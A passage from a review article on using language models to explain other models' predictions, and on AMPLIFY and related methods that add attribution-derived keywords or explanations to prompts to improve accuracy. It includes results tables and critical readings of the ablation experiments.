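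The table shows the average share of the four features that matched the reference, over about 500 loans. The reference for XGBoost was SHAP, and for logistic regression it was each coefficient multiplied by the borrower's value for that feature.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
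| GPT-4-turbo | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would score 4/24, or about 0.17, on average. Without examples, no language model did much better than chance, and half of the scores were well below it. One borrower's predicted probability reveals almost nothing about how a model weighs 24 features, so the language models had to rely on general ideas about what makes a loan risky, which could be sensible and still be wrong about this particular model. Examples helped more with logistic regression. Geng and colleagues attribute this to its contributions being more uniform across borrowers, which would also make them easier to copy.

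The same three language models made only one error in 3,000 attempts when the prompt supplied the ranking and told them to repeat it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed "2 Years" to "2 Months" in the name of a feature. Geng and colleagues conclude that language models should present computed explanations, not replace them, which is roughly how TalkToModel divides the work. However, the copying test was very easy and asked only for a list, so it doesn't show that a paragraph about the ranking would be equally accurate.

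Kroeger and colleagues gave the language model evidence but no feature names, while Geng and colleagues did the reverse. In practice a user would probably supply both, so a correct answer could come from general knowledge instead of the evidence. Researchers could tell which it used by training a target model to depend on an implausible feature and checking whether the language model identifies that feature.

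### Checking the facts behind an explanation

*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) used small problems that a program can solve exactly, which avoided disputes over the right answer. In one, an agent has to cross a slippery four-by-four grid without falling into a hole. A model checker, which works through every possible state, calculates the chance of reaching the goal after each move. Gross and Spieker then asked language models which move was best or worst, which of two positions was safer, or whether the goal had become unreachable.

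They ran these tests in seven environments and favoured questions likely to be hard. Qwen3.5 averaged 0.85, Gemma 4 31B 0.70 and Gemma 3 1B 0.43, while random answers averaged 0.51. Qwen3.5's scores ranged from 0.99 on the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river to 0.59 on a job-scheduling task, where random answers got 0.53. The puzzle is famous, so Qwen3.5 may already have known the solution. Some of the averages also include categories with very few questions. Random answers scored exactly 0 or exactly 1 in several categories, which would be almost impossible with the 20 questions planned for each.

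These questions test the facts an explanation would draw on, not why a particular agent made a particular move. Gross and Spieker describe passing as necessary for faithful explanations. A language model that can't distinguish a safe position from a dangerous one has no basis for explaining a choice between them. But a model that always identifies the best move could still be wrong about why an agent made it, especially if the agent was badly trained and picked the move for a poor reason.

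### Many explanations instead of one

In all of these studies, the language model gives one explanation at a time. Li (2026) argues in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* that any single simplified explanation will fail on some inputs, and proposes collecting several different ones. In Li's system, RashomonLLM, a language model writes rules about the patterns in a dataset, uses them to make predictions, and revises the rules after seeing its mistakes. The system repeats this with many differently worded prompts, hiding a random fifth of the features each time. It then keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the resulting explanations.

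Li compared RashomonLLM with a language model that had only one attempt at an explanation. With GPT-4o on bank customer data, removing a feature that RashomonLLM ranked highly reduced a predictor's AUC, a measure of how well it separates two classes, by 0.039, compared with 0.029 for a feature chosen by a small decision tree and 0.023 for one chosen in the single attempt. The single attempt also came last on data about live stream clicks, where RashomonLLM ran on Qwen3-30B-A3B. On transplant survival, the single attempt beat the only other baseline in this deletion test. A single request therefore looks like a weak way to get an explanation, and testing the explanation by predicting from it seems to help.

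RashomonLLM explains patterns in data and its own predictions, not another model's predictions, so a bank that wanted to know why its existing model refused a loan would still need another method. This difference also affects Li's comparison with SHAP. On invented credit scores, RashomonLLM's feature rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with the formula that generated the scores, compared with 0.71 for SHAP. But SHAP was explaining models fitted to the data, and these may not have learned the formula exactly. A completely faithful explanation of such a model would score lower because of the model's errors.

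## Can post hoc explanations make a language model more accurate?

TalkToModel gives explanations to people. A method called AMPLIFY instead puts explanations into a language model's prompt and aims to help the model answer more questions correctly. Krishna, Ma and colleagues presented it in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023.

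At the time, the standard way to get better answers was chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt contains a few solved examples, each with a rationale that works step by step from the question to the answer. The language model imitates these examples and writes out its own steps before answering. People had to write the rationales, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the need for a new prompt for every task as a disadvantage of the original method. AMPLIFY replaces the written rationale with a list of keywords that a computer can find.

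### From a wrong answer to a prompt

The keywords come from a gradient attribution, but outsiders had no access to the internals of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the calculation takes a lot of compute for very large models. The first step is therefore to choose a proxy model, a small model whose attributions are used in place of the large one's. Krishna and colleagues mostly used GPT-2, which has about 125 million parameters compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and fine-tuned it on the task.

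Next, AMPLIFY needs examples for the prompt. It runs the large model on a validation set (questions with known answers, kept apart from the test) and keeps the ones the model gets wrong. It then ranks these by a misclassification confidence score, which uses the proxy's probabilities:

score = P(wrong label) − P(true label)

Suppose a film review is positive, but GPT-2, the proxy model, gives a probability of 0.80 to "negative", 0.15 to "positive" and 0.05 to "neutral". The score is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. A high score means the proxy is confidently wrong, and the examples with the highest scores go into the prompt.

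In the third step, AMPLIFY calculates how much each word in an example pushes the proxy towards the true label, and keeps the top five as keywords. Krishna and colleagues illustrate this with the review "RRR movie has a great story and amazing visuals", where the keywords for a positive label are "great" and "amazing". The proxy doesn't have to classify the review correctly, because the calculation always uses the true label.

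Finally, AMPLIFY puts the keywords into a fixed sentence between the question and the answer. With three more keywords made up to reach five, the entry for the film review would look like this:

```
RRR movie has a great story and amazing visuals.
The key words: great, amazing, story, visuals, movie are
important clues to predict Positive as the correct answer.
Positive
```

The question that the large model has to answer follows several such entries. Because each example has a keyword sentence before the answer, the model often writes its own keyword sentence before answering. One test question described a machine that short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time, and asked whether the red wire caused a short circuit. The question also stated that the red wire should never touch the battery. With AMPLIFY, GPT-3.5 picked out phrases including "never supposed"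 from that statement and answered correctly. With the other two kinds of prompt, it overlooked the statement and answered incorrectly.

### Results on seven tasks

The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly. "Answers only" means a prompt with solved examples but no rationales. The column for random examples comes from a separate experiment, discussed below.

| Task | Answers only | Chain of thought | AMPLIFY | AMPLIFY, random examples |
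|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snarks (spot the sarcastic sentence) | 75.0 | 69.4 | 91.6 | 69.4 |
| Causal Judgment (did X cause Y?) | 57.8 | 63.1 | 76.3 | 68.4 |
| Ruin Names (find the funny misspelling) | 69.6 | 62.9 | 77.5 | 66.2 |
| Formal Fallacies (is the argument valid?) | 51.4 | 54.6 | 59.9 | 46.7 |
| Translation errors | 43.2 | 54.7 | 60.8 | 53.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 75.2 | 77.9 | 72.9 |
| Coin Flip | 52.9 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 57.8 |
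| Average | 60.8 | 62.9 | 72.7 | 62.0 |

AMPLIFY did best on every task. For GPT-3 the averages were 56.8% with answers only, 58.0% with chain of thought and 67.2% with AMPLIFY. (The seven chain-of-thought scores for GPT-3 actually average 59.4%, so AMPLIFY's lead there is about eight points, not nine.)

In the abstract, Krishna and colleagues describe the improvement as "about 10-25%". This fits the average gains over answer-only prompting, which were 11.9 points for GPT-3.5 and 10.4 for GPT-3, but it is less accurate for single tasks. GPT-3.5 gained 16.6 points on Snarks but only 2.2 on CommonsenseQA, and half of the 14 combinations of task and model gained less than 10 points.

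Some of the test sets also seem to have been very small. All the Snarks percentages are multiples of 1/36, and all the Causal Judgment ones are multiples of 1/38, so these tasks probably had 36 and 38 test questions. If so, the 16.6-point gain on Snarks is a net gain of six questions. In the best case, AMPLIFY corrected six answers and spoiled none, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If it corrected eight and spoiled two, the chance would be about 11%. The consistent direction of the results across seven tasks and two models is better evidence than any single score.

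On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AMPLIFY scored 27.4%, well below the 43.5% for chain of thought but above the 22.7% for prompts whose examples gave only answers. Krishna and colleagues expected it to do worse than chain of thought, since a list of important words can't show how to get from one step of a calculation to the next. They recommend AMPLIFY for tasks that depend on understanding language, where good rationales are hard for people to write.

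### Keywords or hard examples?

AMPLIFY adds keywords to an answers-only prompt and replaces the usual examples with ones the model got wrong, so either change could explain the gain. When Krishna and colleagues kept the keywords but chose the examples at random, GPT-3.5's average accuracy fell from 72.7% to 62.0%, barely above its average with the answers-only prompt. On four of the seven tasks, it did worse than with no keywords. So the choice of examples matters a great deal, and keywords without the right examples seem to do little.

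It is less clear what makes an example effective. Krishna and colleagues also tried the examples with the lowest misclassification confidence, which worked nearly as well as those with the highest, averaging 69.8% compared with 72.7%. If all the examples came from questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong, we would expect a random selection to score between these two figures, not eight points below both. The description of the experiment is ambiguous, but the random examples may have come from the whole validation set, including questions GPT-3.5 could already answer. If so, using questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong mattered most, and ranking them with GPT-2 added only about three points.

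There is some evidence that the keywords matter too. Plain gradients often pick different words from the default method, which multiplies each gradient by the input, and using them lowered GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 72.5% to 68.6%. In prompts with five examples, using five keywords per example instead of two raised average accuracy from 66.0% to 69.4%. These differences suggest the keywords account for a few points of the total gain of about 12, but some tests had so few questions that the differences could be noise.

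The results are stranger when the proxy isn't fine-tuned. GPT-2 alone then got 38.8% on Snarks, where guessing gets 50%, and 7.4% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gets 20%. Yet with this GPT-2 as the proxy, GPT-3.5 scored 88.8% on Snarks, almost 14 points higher than with answers-only prompts. It made similar gains on Causal Judgment and translation errors, but did worse than with answers-only prompts on Ruin Names, Formal Fallacies and CommonsenseQA. Krishna and colleagues credit GPT-2's general understanding of language for the useful keywords. But the gains could equally come from the hard examples, with the keywords contributing nothing. The comparison with a fine-tuned GPT-2 can't settle this, because the proxy both ranks the examples and chooses the keywords, and fine-tuning may change both.

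Choosing the examples with the most faithful explanations gave an average accuracy of 69.7%, three points below the default. The explanations were faithful to GPT-2, and GPT-3.5 may well rely on different words, which could explain the drop.

Two more prompts would help separate the causes. One would use the same hard examples without keywords, and the other would replace the keywords with five random words from each question. The second is needed because the keyword sentence also leads the model to write something before it answers, which might help whatever words the examples contain. Krishna and colleagues report neither experiment.

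### Removing the proxy, and the explanations

*Self-AMPLIFY* (2024), by Bhan and colleagues, removed the proxy. A small language model explains its own answers, either by listing the most important words or by writing out steps after answering, and the method then adds these explanations to the model's prompt. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues criticise Bhan and colleagues for not assessing the quality of the explanations and for comparing the method mainly with AMPLIFY.

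Dhaini and colleagues ran an experiment close to the missing no-keyword one, using written explanations in place of keywords. Each prompt contained six examples that the model had got wrong, shown either with explanations or without them. The model's own explanations followed Self-AMPLIFY's step-writing method, except that the model had the correct answer when it wrote them. Other explanations came from GPT-4o-mini, from o3-mini or, for two datasets, from people. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of four models (GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B).

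| Task | Hard examples, no explanations | With the model's own explanations | With GPT-4o-mini's explanations | No examples, told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA (common sense) | 79.1 | 75.3 | 79.9 | 75.6 |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 72.4 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 59.1 |
| Snarks | 58.7 | 55.6 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| Boolean Expressions (true or false?) | 67.1 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 80.6 |
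| Causal Judgment | 61.9 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 64.8 |
| GSM8K | 72.4 | 69.0 | 76.8 | 80.9 |

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that explanations often improve accuracy, but the gains are concentrated in two tasks. The models' own explanations lowered accuracy on four of the six tasks. GPT-4o-mini's explanations raised it by more than 20 points on Snarks and Boolean Expressions, and changed it by less than five points on the other tasks. With explanations written by people, accuracy was 77.3% on ECQA and 72.6% on e-SNLI, no real improvement over using hard examples alone.

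On Snarks and Boolean Expressions, merely telling the models to reason step by step, with no examples, also beat the hard examples without explanations by more than 13 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from writing something before answering. Dhaini and colleagues have a result that supports this. They shuffled the explanations, so that each example carried one written for a different question. On Snarks, with o3-mini's explanations, accuracy dropped from 81.6% to 75.5%, which is about what the step-by-step instruction achieves by itself. On Boolean Expressions, with GPT-4o-mini's, it dropped from 92.6% to 74.5%, so there the content mattered more. (The shuffled prompts used a different selection of hard examples from those in the table, so the comparison is rough.)

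An explanation's faithfulness again poorly predicted whether it would improve accuracy. Dhaini and colleagues scored the models' own explanations with two automatic measures of faithfulness, which disagreed on about half of them. With either measure, selecting the most faithful explanations raised average accuracy by about one point over random selection, and selecting the least faithful lowered it by about four. For one measure, however, the whole loss came from GSM8K. On the other five tasks, selecting the explanations that measure rated least faithful raised accuracy by almost three points on average.

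None of these experiments puts random keywords in a prompt as a control, but researchers have run similar controls for other uses of explanations. *GrAInS* (2025) uses gradient attributions to choose tokens from the input, then uses them to adjust a language model's internal activations while it answers. Average accuracy on three tests was 50.1% for the unmodified model, 52.8% with randomly chosen tokens and 59.8% with tokens chosen by Integrated Gradients, so most of the improvement came from using attributions to choose the tokens.

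In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to rate conversations. Adding written explanations to the training data reduced the model's test loss, a measure of error, in all 18 combinations of dataset and rating. But random sequences of words also helped if they shared vocabulary with the real explanations. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra text acts as a kind of noise that keeps the model from overfitting, or learning its training examples too exactly. This can't be how AMPLIFY works, because it puts explanations in the prompt and doesn't retrain the model, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that an explanation helps because of its content.

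### Models that write their own reasoning

The scores for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are mostly of historical interest. AMPLIFY generated rationales so that people didn't have to write them, but current models don't need rationales to start reasoning, because developers train them to reason. According to *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), adding a chain-of-thought prompt to such a model can make it less accurate on some tasks.

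*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether worked examples still help language models with mathematics. For the Qwen2.5 models, eight examples with full reasoning were generally no better than a one-line instruction to reason step by step. Replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to the largest of these models, so that model probably wasn't using their content. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B did improve with examples. Cheng and colleagues also found that some of the apparent benefit in earlier tests came from the scoring software, which took the last number in a reply as the answer. The examples taught the models to put their answer there.

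This doesn't prove that AMPLIFY would fail today, since it was always weak at mathematics and Cheng and colleagues didn't test keywords. But a keyword sentence is less useful to a model that already works through a question before answering.

Researchers have since also used attribution to find the faulty part of a prompt. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) describes a system that splits a prompt into segments, removes them one at a time, and measures how each removal changes the results on examples the model got wrong. It then generates feedback on four of the segments to guide the next version of the prompt. Because this method needs no gradients, it can compute attributions for the model that will use the prompt rather than for a proxy. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) similarly proposes that people who write prompts by hand could use a heatmap to find the words that contributed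 most to a wrong answer, then rewrite them.
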